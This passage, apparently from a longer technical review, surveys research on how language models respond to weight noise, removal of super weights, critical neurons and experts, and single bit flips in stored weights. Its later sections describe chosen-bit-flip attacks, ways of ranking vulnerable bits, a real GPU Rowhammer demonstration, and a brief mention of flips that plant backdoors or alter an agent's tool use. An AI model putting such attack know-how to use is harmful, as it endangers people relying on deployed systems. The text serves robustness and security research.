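Dufour and colleagues first tested whether the noise had to affect the whole network. When they added noise to every weight, selection and voting raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's Countdown score from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to only one decoder block (one of the model's layers) produced much of this gain, whichever block they chose. Within the first block, adding noise to a single component, such as one weight matrix, produced at least 85% of the gain.

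They then froze the weights. Each member of the voting group received its own list of random numbers ε, one for every token in the vocabulary, and added them, scaled by σ, to the model's output scores at every step. This multiplies each token's probability by e^(σε), before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. With σ = 2, the scale used for OLMo, a random number of 1 multiplies a token's probability by about 7.4 relative to a token whose number is 0. The numbers stay the same for every question, so a member whose numbers make useful tokens more likely on the selection questions may also do well on new ones.

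With 1,000 members to select from, this method raised OLMo's MATH-500 score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noise in all weights. The difference depended heavily on the number of members, since noise in all weights reached 80.7% with 5,000. For a fairer comparison, Dufour and colleagues gave both methods 5,000 members and used Gan and Isola's released code. Across four models and seven tasks, they found no significant difference in 22 of the 28 model-task pairs. The output bias was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three.

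Not all 22 ties are informative. On a chemistry task, all three Qwen models scored exactly 31.9% with both methods, which is the score for always naming the most common type of reaction. Some other estimates are imprecise. For the smallest model on MATH-500, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to +4.0 points.

For the strongest model, even selection was often unnecessary. Dufour and colleagues drew 50 ordinary random answers per question from the unmodified OLMo model and took a majority vote. This scored 92.0% on Countdown, compared with 91.8% for weight noise and 91.6% for the output bias. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for majority voting with the same model and task. The discrepancy matters because weight noise looks special only if ordinary voting scores poorly. Selection was more useful with weaker models. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model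 scored 24.9% with ordinary voting, 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with the output bias.

### Weight noise as a shift in output scores

To explain why such different kinds of noise have similar effects, Dufour and colleagues use a first-order approximation. For an input x, let z be the list of output scores and J(x) the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. Then

z(x, θ + σε) ≈ z(x, θ) + σJ(x)ε

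Small noise anywhere in the network shifts the output scores by an amount that is roughly linear in the noise. This was tested on fixed pieces of text, only at positions where noise changed the highest-scoring token. At a noise scale of 0.001, the linear approximation predicted the new token correctly in 89.7% of cases. This fell to 75.9% at 0.002 and 47.2% at 0.004, so the approximation is less accurate at the larger noise scales in the original method. The test also doesn't cover text that a model writes itself, where one changed token alters what follows.

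The approximation alone doesn't rule out specialists. A sufficiently short fine-tuning step also shifts the scores by about J(x) times the weight change, and fine-tuning can produce a specialist. Because this shift depends on the input, a weight change could raise a token's score in arithmetic and lower it in chemistry, whereas the fixed bias shifts a token's score equally on every input. The experiments are stronger evidence than the approximation because they show that the fixed bias achieves similar gains without this flexibility.

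Combining the two kinds of noise gave little extra benefit. On nine of twelve model-task pairs, the combination did no better than the better of the two alone. This suggests that both kinds of noise supply much the same variation.

### Evidence for useful models nearby

Dufour and colleagues concede that their results don't rule out useful structure near the pre-trained weights. They also tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest solution density at 32 billion.

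One of their arguments against a thicket is weak. They found that the noise directions of the 50 best copies were no more alike than random directions, with an average cosine close to zero. But the average cosine would also be close to zero if there were a single useful direction and every selected copy had moved unusually far along it. If each copy had moved 2.7 standard deviations along that direction in a space of seven billion dimensions, the average cosine would be only about one billionth, far too small for the test to detect.

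Cendra and colleagues found some evidence that better single models do exist. They used earlier scores to choose which weight changes to try next, instead of drawing copies blindly. One of ten searches around the 3-billion-weight Qwen model found a copy that scored 34.5% on new Countdown questions, compared with 15.5% for the original. The ten searches averaged 19.7%, and later searches didn't find the better region again.

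Results from image models suggest otherwise. Dufour and colleagues added noise to the weights of the image-recognition network DINOv3 and trained a new output layer for each copy, so that any improvement in its internal features could show up. This raised accuracy in the worst-scoring region of a satellite-image test by one point, while adding a random bias to the unmodified network's class scores raised it by 6.2 points. The two tests with substantial gains involved a shift between training and test data, and correcting how often the model chose each class produced most or all of the improvement.

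### Steady averages and changing answers

The thicket and basin experiments used overlapping noise scales. At a scale of 0.001, Qwen2.5-7B is still inside its GSM8K basin, but the larger scales in the voting experiments are outside the range where its score stayed constant. Chen and colleagues plotted one random direction for each model, whereas Gan and Isola compared hundreds. GSM8K is the only benchmark in both main sets of experiments, and Gan and Isola didn't test safety, so their results don't show whether refusals vary from copy to copy. The results are consistent for the smallest model, in which Chen and colleagues found no flat basin and Gan and Isola found no copies that matched the original on GSM8K.

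Individual copies of OLMo scored a little under 70% on Countdown, while votes by 50 of them scored about 91%. Voting couldn't improve the score if every copy gave the same answers, so the copies must make different mistakes. This doesn't show that any copy is a specialist, because voting can help even when no copy is better than another. If each of 50 copies had an independent 60% chance of answering any question correctly, more than half of them would be right on about 90% of questions.

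Researchers who compress language models have a direct measure of such changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) defines flips as the percentage of answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. A wrong answer that becomes a different wrong answer doesn't count.

A model's output scores can also shift without flipping its answers. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Flip*, stored the weights of a model that answers questions about images at four bits each. Its accuracy barely changed and 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, or about 2.9%, but the scores behind its yes-or-no answers could still shift. The size of a shift in probabilities limits how many token choices can change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 802 compressed and perturbed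 configurations and found that this theoretical limit allows several times more changed choices than compression produces.

Answers can flip even when the weights stay the same. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) notes that this can happen after switching to different software for running the model, restarting it, or processing questions in different batches. To measure the effect of a weight change, researchers therefore need to know how many answers flip without one.

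## Removing single weights from language models

Researchers noticed unusually large values inside transformers years before anyone broke a language model by removing one weight. Yu and colleagues trace these reports to 2021, when Kovaleva and colleagues found a few outsized weights in BERT that emerged early in pre-training. Disabling them badly damaged the model. In 2024 Sun and colleagues described massive activations, internal values far larger than the rest that appear in the same place whatever the input. Su, Li and colleagues report in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) that these can be up to 100,000 times as large as other activations.

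Yu and colleagues connected the two findings by showing that the massive activation in each model they examined depended on a few weights, which they named super weights. Most of the models had no more than three, and none had more than six.

### One weight in Llama-7B

Llama-7B has a single super weight. Yu and colleagues set it to zero in one version of the model. In another, they kept it and zeroed 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger. They tested each version, without further training, on seven multiple-choice and word-prediction tests, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

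| Version of Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy, seven tests | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67 | 70.1% | 73.5% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% | 0.5% |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 721 | 50.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing would score about 30% on average, so a model without its super weight does little better than chance. It still gives common tokens somewhat more probability than rare ones, though. Llama-7B's perplexity without the weight is 1,211, and it would be 32,000 if the model gave each of its 32,000 tokens the same probability.

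### How one weight affects the next word

The perceptron in each layer computes a set of hidden values, and an output matrix converts them back into the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Super weights are in these output matrices, usually in an early layer. Yu and colleagues found that one hidden value is already large when it reaches the matrix, and that the super weight multiplies it to produce a massive activation. For example, if the hidden value is 400 and the weight is 2, their product adds 800 to one entry of the list, while the thousands of other terms in the same sum might add up to about 1. Setting the super weight to zero reduced the massive activation by 75%, which is good evidence that the weight causes it.

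Skip connections then carry the massive activation through the rest of the network at almost the same size, because each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it.

In the model's output, the super weight makes common function words and punctuation less likely. Across 500 prompts, removing it from Llama-7B roughly doubled the probability of "the", and multiplied the probability of the full stop by five and the comma by ten. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

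It is less clear how the massive activation produces this effect. Su and colleagues describe one route, through the normalisation step that precedes each part of a layer. Suppose a token's list has 4,096 entries, most of them about 1 in size and one equal to 1,000. Normalisation divides the list by its root-mean-square value, here about 15.7, so the ordinary entries shrink to about 0.06. The token then has little content to pass on, yet other tokens direct most of their attention to it. Such a token, usually the first in the text, is called an attention sink. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when a part of the attention layer has nothing useful to contribute, the sink is a harmless place for its weights to go.

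The evidence conflicts on whether removal destroys attention sinks. Yu and colleagues expected the sinks to disappear when they removed the super weight, but the sinks persisted even though the model's quality collapsed. Su and colleagues removed whole blocks of weights from a different type of model, and attention to the sink fell by about 90% or more. The results may differ because removing the single weight left a quarter of the massive activation in place. In the example above, the remaining entry of 250 would still be far larger than the rest. If this explanation is right, something other than the loss of its sinks must have caused Llama-7B's collapse.

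Yu and colleagues report that restoring the massive activation by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, and conclude that the super weight must also act in other ways, for instance through its effect on other tokens. The true figure may be lower, because two of the seven scores may be copying errors. Those two, on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the original model's scores to the second decimal place, while the other five remain far below the original's and recovered about 31% of their lost accuracy. Measured by loss on Wikipedia text, the recovery was only about 10%.

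### Importance and sensitivity to slight changes

Setting a weight to zero changes it by 100%. The collapse of Llama-7B therefore shows that the model needs its super weight, but not that the weight must have exactly its trained value.

To find out how much a super weight's value matters, Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3. In four models, average accuracy was slightly higher with a factor above 1 than with the original weight. Llama-7B improved from 70.1% to 70.5%, and the other three improved by a tenth of a percentage point or less. Luck could explain gains this small, since the factor was chosen for scoring best on the same tests, but a moderate increase in the super weight did no visible harm.

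Compression experiments support this. Rounding weights and activations to eight bits slightly changes most of the network's weights, usually including the super weight, but it raised Llama-7B's perplexity only from 5.68 to 5.83.

Removing the super weight raised the loss on Wikipedia text by about 5.4. On a second-order estimate, in which the rise grows with the square of the change, a 10% change would raise the loss by about 0.05 and a 1% change by about 0.0005. These figures could be too low, because loss tends to level off once a model has broken down, but they show how a model can need a weight and still tolerate small changes to it. A factor of 3 is also modest compared with some bit flips, which can make a weight many orders of magnitude larger.

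### Five models that collapsed and five that did not

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal experiment on ten models in 2026. In five of them, they zeroed weights at positions they attribute to Yu and colleagues, although Yu and colleagues' published list doesn't include one of the five, Llama-3-8B. All five models collapsed. The table reports accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four possible answers each.

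| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | too large to compute | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | too large to compute | 80.8% | 25.1% |

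Removing these weights moves the model a tiny distance in weight space. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.83, so removing two moves the model by at most about 1.2. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 on each of its 1.28 billion weights would move it three times as far.

OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, even though its perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold. The test measures only which of four fixed answers the model assigns the highest probability, and that ranking can stay the same even when the model can no longer write a sentence.

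In the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues chose two weights each by magnitude alone, and removing them had no measurable effect. These models were Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers infer that the collapse doesn't occur in all language models, but acknowledge that magnitude may be a poor way to choose weights.

The second explanation is more convincing. Choosing by size would probably have failed in Llama-7B too, where the super weight wasn't the largest weight and removing 7,000 other large ones did little. Su and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-1B, one of the five supposedly unaffected models. They removed four weights, chosen for their role in producing massive activations, and asked the model to solve 3x + 7 = 25. It produced repeated fragments of words, but it solved the equation when they removed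 randomly chosen weights instead. This is a single printed example, but together with the earlier null result it shows that the choice of weights matters. The number removed may also matter, since removing two of four critical weights might not be enough to disrupt the model.

The null results for the other four models don't rule out super weights, but no one has yet shown that these models have them.

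### Neurons that matter only in combination

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, set the outputs of whole neurons to zero. This is a much larger change than removing one weight, because each neuron combines thousands of weights. They looked for the smallest group of neurons whose removal raised perplexity at least tenfold, and found such groups in all 21 models they tested, which had 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The groups contained 3 to 45 neurons, mostly in the same kind of output matrix where super weights occur. The models included Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, so at least three of the models or model families with null results do have very small groups of critical neurons.

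The damage varied widely between models. Removing three neurons from Qwen2.5-72B raised its perplexity from about 10 to 22,400, and its scores on all seven benchmarks fell to zero. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing 45 neurons raised perplexity only from 7.4 to 101, and removing up to 1,000 didn't produce a hundredfold rise.

Removing only some of the neurons in a critical group did little harm. In the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, Qin and colleagues tried removing every combination of the four critical neurons. Perplexity was 17.9 with all four intact, no higher than 18.5 after they removed any one, and no higher than 24.9 after they removed any three. With all four removed, it was about 1.6 million. Giving every token in the model's vocabulary the same probability would have produced a perplexity of only about 128,000.

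These measurements also test the second-order approximation. If the loss were a quadratic function of the four neurons' strengths, the results for single neurons and pairs would determine the effect of removing all four. Calculated this way, the loss should rise by about 0.27, giving a perplexity of about 23. The actual rise was 11.4, more than 40 times as large.

Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining neurons compensate until the last one is gone. They found that complete removal did more damage than any partial change they tried, which again suggests these neurons are necessary but not especially sensitive to slight changes.

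Fine-tuning a base model into a chat model seems to leave its critical weights and neurons in the same positions. Qin and colleagues identified three neurons in the chat version of Qwen2.5-72B. When they removed the same three from the base model, its perplexity rose from 5.5 to 51,351. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same positions in the base and chat versions of two other models.

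### Critical experts in larger models

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small perceptrons, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in 2025, has 6,144 experts. Su and colleagues disabled three of them, which together contain about 14 million weights, or roughly 0.05% of the model.

Disabling three specific experts cut the model's GSM8K score from 89.6% to 42.4% when it answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning switched on, its score on the harder MATH-500 problems fell from 88.0% to 1.4%. Disabling three random experts had almost no effect on either score. In Mixtral-8x7B, an older model with fewer and larger experts, removing one of its 256 experts cut average accuracy on nine tests from 67.8% to 49.4%.

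The critical experts produce the massive activations in these models. When Su and colleagues removed all three critical experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the massive activations disappeared. They also removed three individual weights from the same model. Given a simple equation, the model then began its answer sensibly but went on to repeat one phrase over and over. They give no benchmark scores for this version, so the evidence that single weights are critical in mixture-of-experts models is much weaker than the evidence for whole experts.

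Perplexity can badly understate the damage. Removing ten of DeepSeek-R1's 15,677 experts raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its MATH-500 score fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. A perplexity test always gives the model the correct preceding text, so a mistake on one token doesn't affect the next. A reasoning model has to continue from its own mistakes for thousands of tokens, and the pruned DeepSeek-R1 fell into repetition. In OLMo-7B, by contrast, perplexity rose hugely but the loss of accuracy was fairly small.

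Su and colleagues suggest that the damaged models repeat themselves because they can no longer detect where a text should end. They trained a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features and applied it to Llama-3.2-1B. The features most closely tied to the super weights responded strongly to the end-of-text marker. This plausibly explains the repetition, but not the loss of accuracy on short multiple-choice questions.

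### Models designed to avoid massive activations

How super weights gain their influence during training is still an open question, according to Apple's summary of the work by Yu and colleagues. But they may not be inevitable, since several design changes reduce the massive activations they produce. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models and the Chinese model MiMo-V2-Flash include a separate, trainable target for attention, so no ordinary token has to act as a sink. The developers of LongCat-Flash, another Chinese model, added a penalty during pre-training that suppresses both attention sinks and massive activations.

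If super weights matter mainly because they create massive activations, these newer models should depend on them less. The removal experiments above did not test this prediction, because none included such a model. The restoration experiment on Llama-7B is also a reason for caution, since much of the damage remained after Yu and colleagues restored the massive activation.

### Important weights are hard to train on their own

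Fine-tuning only the most important weights, which might seem efficient, made the two OLMo models much less accurate. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 of these weights on ARC-Easy questions and froze the rest. OLMo-1B's accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, which is what guessing would achieve, and OLMo-7B's fell from 73.3% to about 26%. Loss on the training questions went down while perplexity on other text rose sharply, so the models were memorising their training data and losing their other abilities.

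They then trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the output matrices of OLMo-1B, leaving out the important ones, and accuracy rose to 64.2%. Training so few weights therefore isn't harmful in itself, although this comparison rests on a single run. A low-rank adapter on the same matrices reached 68.8%.

Adding the weights next to each important one in its matrix, up to 36,864 in total, didn't help. This result has limited value because the order of hidden units in a network is arbitrary, so adjacent weights in a matrix needn't be related.

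The important weights had an average size of about 0.2 and changed by an average of about 8%, or roughly 0.017 each. For 4,096 weights, that amounts to a displacement of about 1.1. Subramanian and colleagues don't report how far the random weights moved, but they used a version of Adam, an optimiser that takes steps of similar size for weights with very different gradients. If the random weights moved about as far, the two runs had nearly the same displacement but opposite results. Relative change would be an even worse guide to the effect on the model. Weights near the important ones were about 58 times smaller, so if the random weights were also around that size, a move of 0.017 would have changed them by several times their own value, but the model improved.

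It isn't certain which weights the failed runs trained. Subramanian and colleagues say when describing their methods that they ranked weights by size, but when discussing limitations that they used the positions found by Yu and colleagues, who listed only two for OLMo-1B. A set of 100 or more must therefore consist mostly of other weights. The random weights also weren't a perfect match for the important ones, because only 52 of the 100 largest weights were in output matrices. The experiment is better evidence that training only a model's largest weights fails than that super weights in particular can't be trained.

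Subramanian and colleagues offer an explanation based on the size of the activations that these weights multiply. If a weight's input is 1, raising the weight by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the output. If its input is 1,000, the same change adds 10. With the larger input, the gradient is 1,000 times as large, and in a simplified one-layer calculation the curvature is a million times as large. Steps that suit ordinary weights could then be far too long for a super weight, and each overshoot could lead to another large correction. The researchers present this feedback loop only as a possible mechanism because they haven't measured the curvature at these positions.

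## Flipped bits in stored weights

A hardware fault that flips one bit of a stored weight can change the weight by more than its own size, whereas setting the weight to zero changes it by exactly that size. Radiation, voltage noise and ageing chips flip bits at random, and attackers can flip them on purpose.

### How one flipped bit changes a weight

Many deployed language models store each weight as an eight-bit integer q. A group of weights shares a scale s, and the model computes with the product s × q. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, choose the scale so that the largest weight in each matrix becomes 127 or −127. The eight bits represent the integer

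q = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀

where each b is 0 or 1, so flipping b₇, the sign bit, shifts the integer by 128 steps.

If the largest weight in a matrix is 0.5, one step is about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.01 is stored as the nearest integer, 3. Flipping that integer's sign bit gives −125, which represents about −0.49. This changes the stored weight by about 0.504, slightly more than the largest weight in the matrix. No other single-bit flip in an eight-bit integer causes a larger change.

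Floating-point formats have no such tight limit. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits, and represents an ordinary number as

w = ± 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + m/128)

where e and m are the whole numbers that the exponent and mantissa bits spell out. The number 0.01 is about 2⁻⁷ × 1.28, so e is 120. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it raises e to 248 and the weight to 2¹²¹ × 1.28, or about 3.4 × 10³⁶. The table shows what each possible flip does to this weight.

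| Bit flipped in 0.01 | Weight afterwards | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sign bit | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Top exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| Any of the next four exponent bits | almost zero | 0.01 |
| Any of the last three exponent bits | 0.16, 0.04 or 0.02 | up to 0.15 |
| Any of the seven mantissa bits | 0.008 to 0.014 | up to 0.004 |

In bfloat16, every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a zero as its top exponent bit, and flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. Most weights in language models are well below 1, so about one random flip in sixteen does this, while the other fifteen have comparatively little effect. A top-bit flip does less damage in float16, another 16-bit format, because it has only five exponent bits. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, give the example of a float16 weight of 0.5, which becomes 32,768.

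Changing one bit is therefore often a very long move through weight space. Qwen2.5-7B and its mathematics version are 1,821 units apart, which is tiny compared with 10³⁶. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) compares number formats and rates integers as much more resilient than floating-point numbers, because an integer's error has a modest upper limit. However, the scale shared by a group of integer weights is a weak point, because it is usually a floating-point number and a flip in it changes every weight in the group.

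### Random faults

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* that data-centre memory with error correction typically has between one wrong bit in a trillion and one in 100 billion. A model with seven billion weights in bfloat16 takes up 112 billion bits, so it would contain about 0.1 to 1 wrong bits on average. In hardware exposed to radiation, the error rate can reach one bit in 100,000.

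*Rotated Robustness* describes trials at a much higher rate, three flips per 10,000 bits, in the eight-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model. Each of the 500 trials flipped roughly 200,000 bits. Most left perplexity close to its normal value of about 25, but 26 trials (5.2%) pushed it above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. The researchers then replayed the flips one at a time from some of the trials in which the model collapsed. Some single flips could wreck the model on their own, so most of the other flips in those trials were probably irrelevant.

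Larger models mostly kept working at the same fault rate. In 1,000 trials with about 15.5 million flips each, Llama-2-7B exceeded a perplexity of 100 only once. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded it in 34 of 1,000 trials, so size alone doesn't protect a model.

The contrast between random and worst-case directions also appears when stored bits flip. In these trials, three flips per 10,000 bits produce a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 integer steps per weight. Over the 6.5 billion affected weights in Llama-2-7B, that adds up to a displacement of about 206,000 steps, or 1,600 times the length of one sign-bit flip. This comparison is rough because it treats all steps as equally long, although the scale varies within the model. These random flips did no serious harm in 999 of 1,000 trials, whereas one particular sign-bit flip raised the model's perplexity from 5.2 to about 21,800.

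Models in bfloat16 tolerate far fewer random flips than eight-bit models. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) ran 100 trials at each of several fault rates, flipping bits in both weights and activations. At one flip per billion bits, Llama-3.2-1B did no better than guessing on four-choice science questions in most trials. That rate works out to about 2,500 flips per trial, whereas the eight-bit version of the same model withstood 2.3 million flips in 999 of 1,000 trials. The comparison isn't exact, because Ko and colleagues counted 156 billion activations and one billion weights, so nearly all of their flips affected activations, which are temporary, rather than stored weights.

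When Ko and colleagues restricted the faults to one bit position at a time, the results matched the arithmetic. Flips in sign and mantissa bits had no significant effect until the rate reached one in 100,000. Flips in the top exponent bit broke the model in 10 of 100 trials, at an average of 1.5 flips per trial. If each flip acts independently, about 7% of these flips break the model, so even an enormous change to a weight is often harmless.

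Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit per trial in three float16 language models. Flips in weights lowered average accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by about 5 points on HumanEval, a programming test. These averages more likely reflect severe harm in a few trials than slight harm in every trial, because results in the trials by Ko and colleagues varied widely at any one fault rate.

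Some damaged models still write fluently. Wen and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights of models that solve competition mathematics problems and sorted the damaged answers by type. At low fault rates, most were grammatical text with faulty reasoning, so a reader could easily miss the effects of a few flips. At intermediate rates, some answers switched language or stopped early, and at high rates most consisted of malformed text. In programming tasks the transition was much sharper, and above one flip per billion bits all the damaged answers were malformed. These proportions include only answers that went wrong, so they don't measure how often a flip causes an error.

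### Chosen flips, from image classifiers to language models

Research on single flips began with image classifiers. Earlier work had suggested that such networks were robust, since one lost no more than 5% of its accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) examined individual flips in 19 classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. Every network had at least one bit whose flip removed more than 90% of the network's accuracy. In most networks, between 40% and 50% of weights contained a bit whose flip removed more than 10%.

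Hong and colleagues traced the damage to spikes in a weight's value. The share of vulnerable weights was close to half because many of the networks used ReLU, which turns a huge negative number into a harmless zero but passes on a huge positive one. When the researchers replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative numbers through, the share in a small digit classifier rose from 50% to 99%. Capping the activations reduced the share in AlexNet from 47% to 3%. In the same year, Rakin and colleagues published an attack that ruined image classifiers with a few chosen flips.

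A chosen flip can badly damage a model without creating a spike. Guo and colleagues considered only flips that kept the changed weight within the range of the other weights in its layer. In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, such a flip moves the model by at most 2. One of these flips cut the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B in bfloat16 from 71% to zero. By comparison, random noise with a total length of 87 had barely affected the same model's benchmark scores.

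Guo and colleagues got the same result, an MMLU score of zero after one flip, in all seven bfloat16 models they tested, which had 1.7 to 14 billion weights. A score of zero is worse than guessing, presumably because the damaged models no longer produced valid answers. They kept the best of three runs and scored each model on only 100 questions, but neither choice could explain a fall of this size. Flips chosen for their effect on MMLU also reduced two models' scores to zero on GSM8K and on a test of judging whether film reviews are positive.

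When Guo and colleagues flipped bits only in eight-bit weights, one flip was enough to push accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. The limited range of integers therefore protects models well against random faults but only partly against chosen ones. The choice of bit also matters a lot in floating-point models. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small Qwen model had 94% accuracy on film reviews after 500 chosen sign flips. They found a different bit whose flip alone reduced the model's accuracy on those reviews to zero.

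### Comparing five ways to choose a bit

Most earlier methods chose several bits to flip together. Wang and colleagues tested how much damage each chosen bit does alone. For each of three language models, they took the top 64 candidates from each of five published ranking methods. They then flipped one candidate at a time in an eight-bit version of the affected matrix and restored the model before trying the next.

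Before any bits were flipped, the models had perplexities between 8.4 and 13.6. The table labels the ranking methods A to E. It shows how many of 64 flips raised perplexity to at least 1,000 and how many reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU questions by at least half.

| Method | Llama-2-7B: perplexity ≥ 1,000 | Llama-2-7B: half of accuracy lost | Mistral-7B: perplexity ≥ 1,000 | Mistral-7B: half of accuracy lost | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity ≥ 1,000 | Gemma-2-2B: half of accuracy lost |
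|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 61 | 1 | 48 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 3 | 3 |

The results depended heavily on the ranking method. On Llama-2-7B, the number of flips that raised perplexity to at least 1,000 ranged from 0 to 61 across the five methods. No method was best on every model. Method D's flips severely damaged two models but did not harm Gemma-2-2B. These counts cover only each method's top-ranked candidates, so they don't measure what share of a model's bits is dangerous. A low count is also weak evidence that a model is safe, because a better method might find bits that these five missed.

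For Llama-2-7B, the perplexity and accuracy results seem to conflict. Under method D, 61 of the 64 flips raised perplexity to at least 1,000, but only one reduced accuracy by at least half. The choice of half as the threshold explains most of this. The model normally scored 47.1%, and guessing among four options would score 25%, so a model reduced to pure guessing would lose only 47% of its accuracy. Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so falling to 25% would be a 61% loss. The other 63 flips reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy by between a tenth and half, which is compatible with near-total failure.

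Gemma-2-2B was much harder to damage, and no method found more than three flips that raised its perplexity to at least 1,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that its activations may have less extreme outliers, but they did not test this. Guo and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that Gemma models are more robust in eight-bit form. Gemma3-12B was an exception on both of their tests, as no single flip of an eight-bit weight was enough.

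### The same flips in models that process images

Developers often build a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by connecting an image-processing network to an existing language model and training the combination. Wang and colleagues tested nine such models, three built on each of the three language models. In each one, they flipped the same bits they had already chosen in the original language model, without searching for new ones.

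On questions about images, each of method D's 64 candidates still cut accuracy by at least half in all three Llama-based models, and 62 or 63 of them did so in the Mistral-based models. In the Gemma-based models, only method E did this, using five or six flips. The Llama results look worse than on MMLU partly because these questions have no fixed options, so guessing scores almost zero.

Further training had changed the language models' weights in at least some of these systems, but many of the fragile positions stayed fragile. Critical weights and neurons also keep their positions when a base model becomes a chat model. Evidently, a model can move some distance through weight space and learn a new kind of task without losing its most vulnerable points.

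### Steady accuracy with repetitive answers

Some flips barely changed accuracy but made a model's answers repetitive. With method E, Llama-2-7B kept more than 90% of its normal accuracy after at least 14 of the 64 flips but gave the same answer to more than half of the questions. In most of these cases, that answer was "A".

Accuracy can remain steady when a model's guesses change, because each guess can have the same chance of being right. Suppose a model reliably answers 29.5% of four-choice questions correctly and guesses the rest. It will score about 47.1%, the same as Llama-2-7B. If it answers "A" whenever it would have guessed, and the correct letters are evenly spread, its expected score stays the same, but about 78% of its answers are now "A".

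Conversely, at least 31 of method E's flips each halved Mistral-7B's accuracy without making any one answer dominate. Method D typically caused a third kind of failure, in which the model's most likely first token wasn't any of the four letters. This happened on at least 90% of questions for 60 of the 64 flips in Llama-2-7B. The most common outputs included line breaks and blank space. Measuring accuracy alone would miss the first kind of change and wouldn't distinguish the other two.

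Flipping chosen bits can also alter specific behaviours, including safety-related ones. *Rotated Robustness* cites studies in which such flips created a backdoor or changed which tools an AI agent used.

### Faults in real memory

The experiments on language models described so far used software to simulate faults. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar deliberately flipped bits in the memory of a real graphics processor, an Nvidia A6000. This was the first such demonstration on a separate graphics card. They produced eight flips, and a single one could reduce the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points. SecurityWeek reported that the largest drop was from 80% to 0.1%. AlexNet, one of the five, normally scores only about 56% on this kind of test, so the differences between the drops probably reflect how accurate the networks were to begin with.

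Lin and colleagues had switched off the card's error correction. A common form of it repairs any single flipped bit in a block of memory, so it would normally undo the kind of change they made. Some operators leave error correction off because it can slow the card and reduce its usable memory. Nvidia confirmed the vulnerability. The demonstration shows that someone can cause a ruinous flip in real hardware, but it used image classifiers with 16-bit weights, not language models.

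Error correction can't fix every memory error. Ko and colleagues recount that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors for 54 days and attributed 72 unexpected interruptions, an average of one every 18 hours, to memory errors that the hardware couldn't correct. In these cases the hardware detected the error and the job stopped, which wastes computing time but is safer than continuing with a corrupted weight.

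### Large activations and the rotation defence

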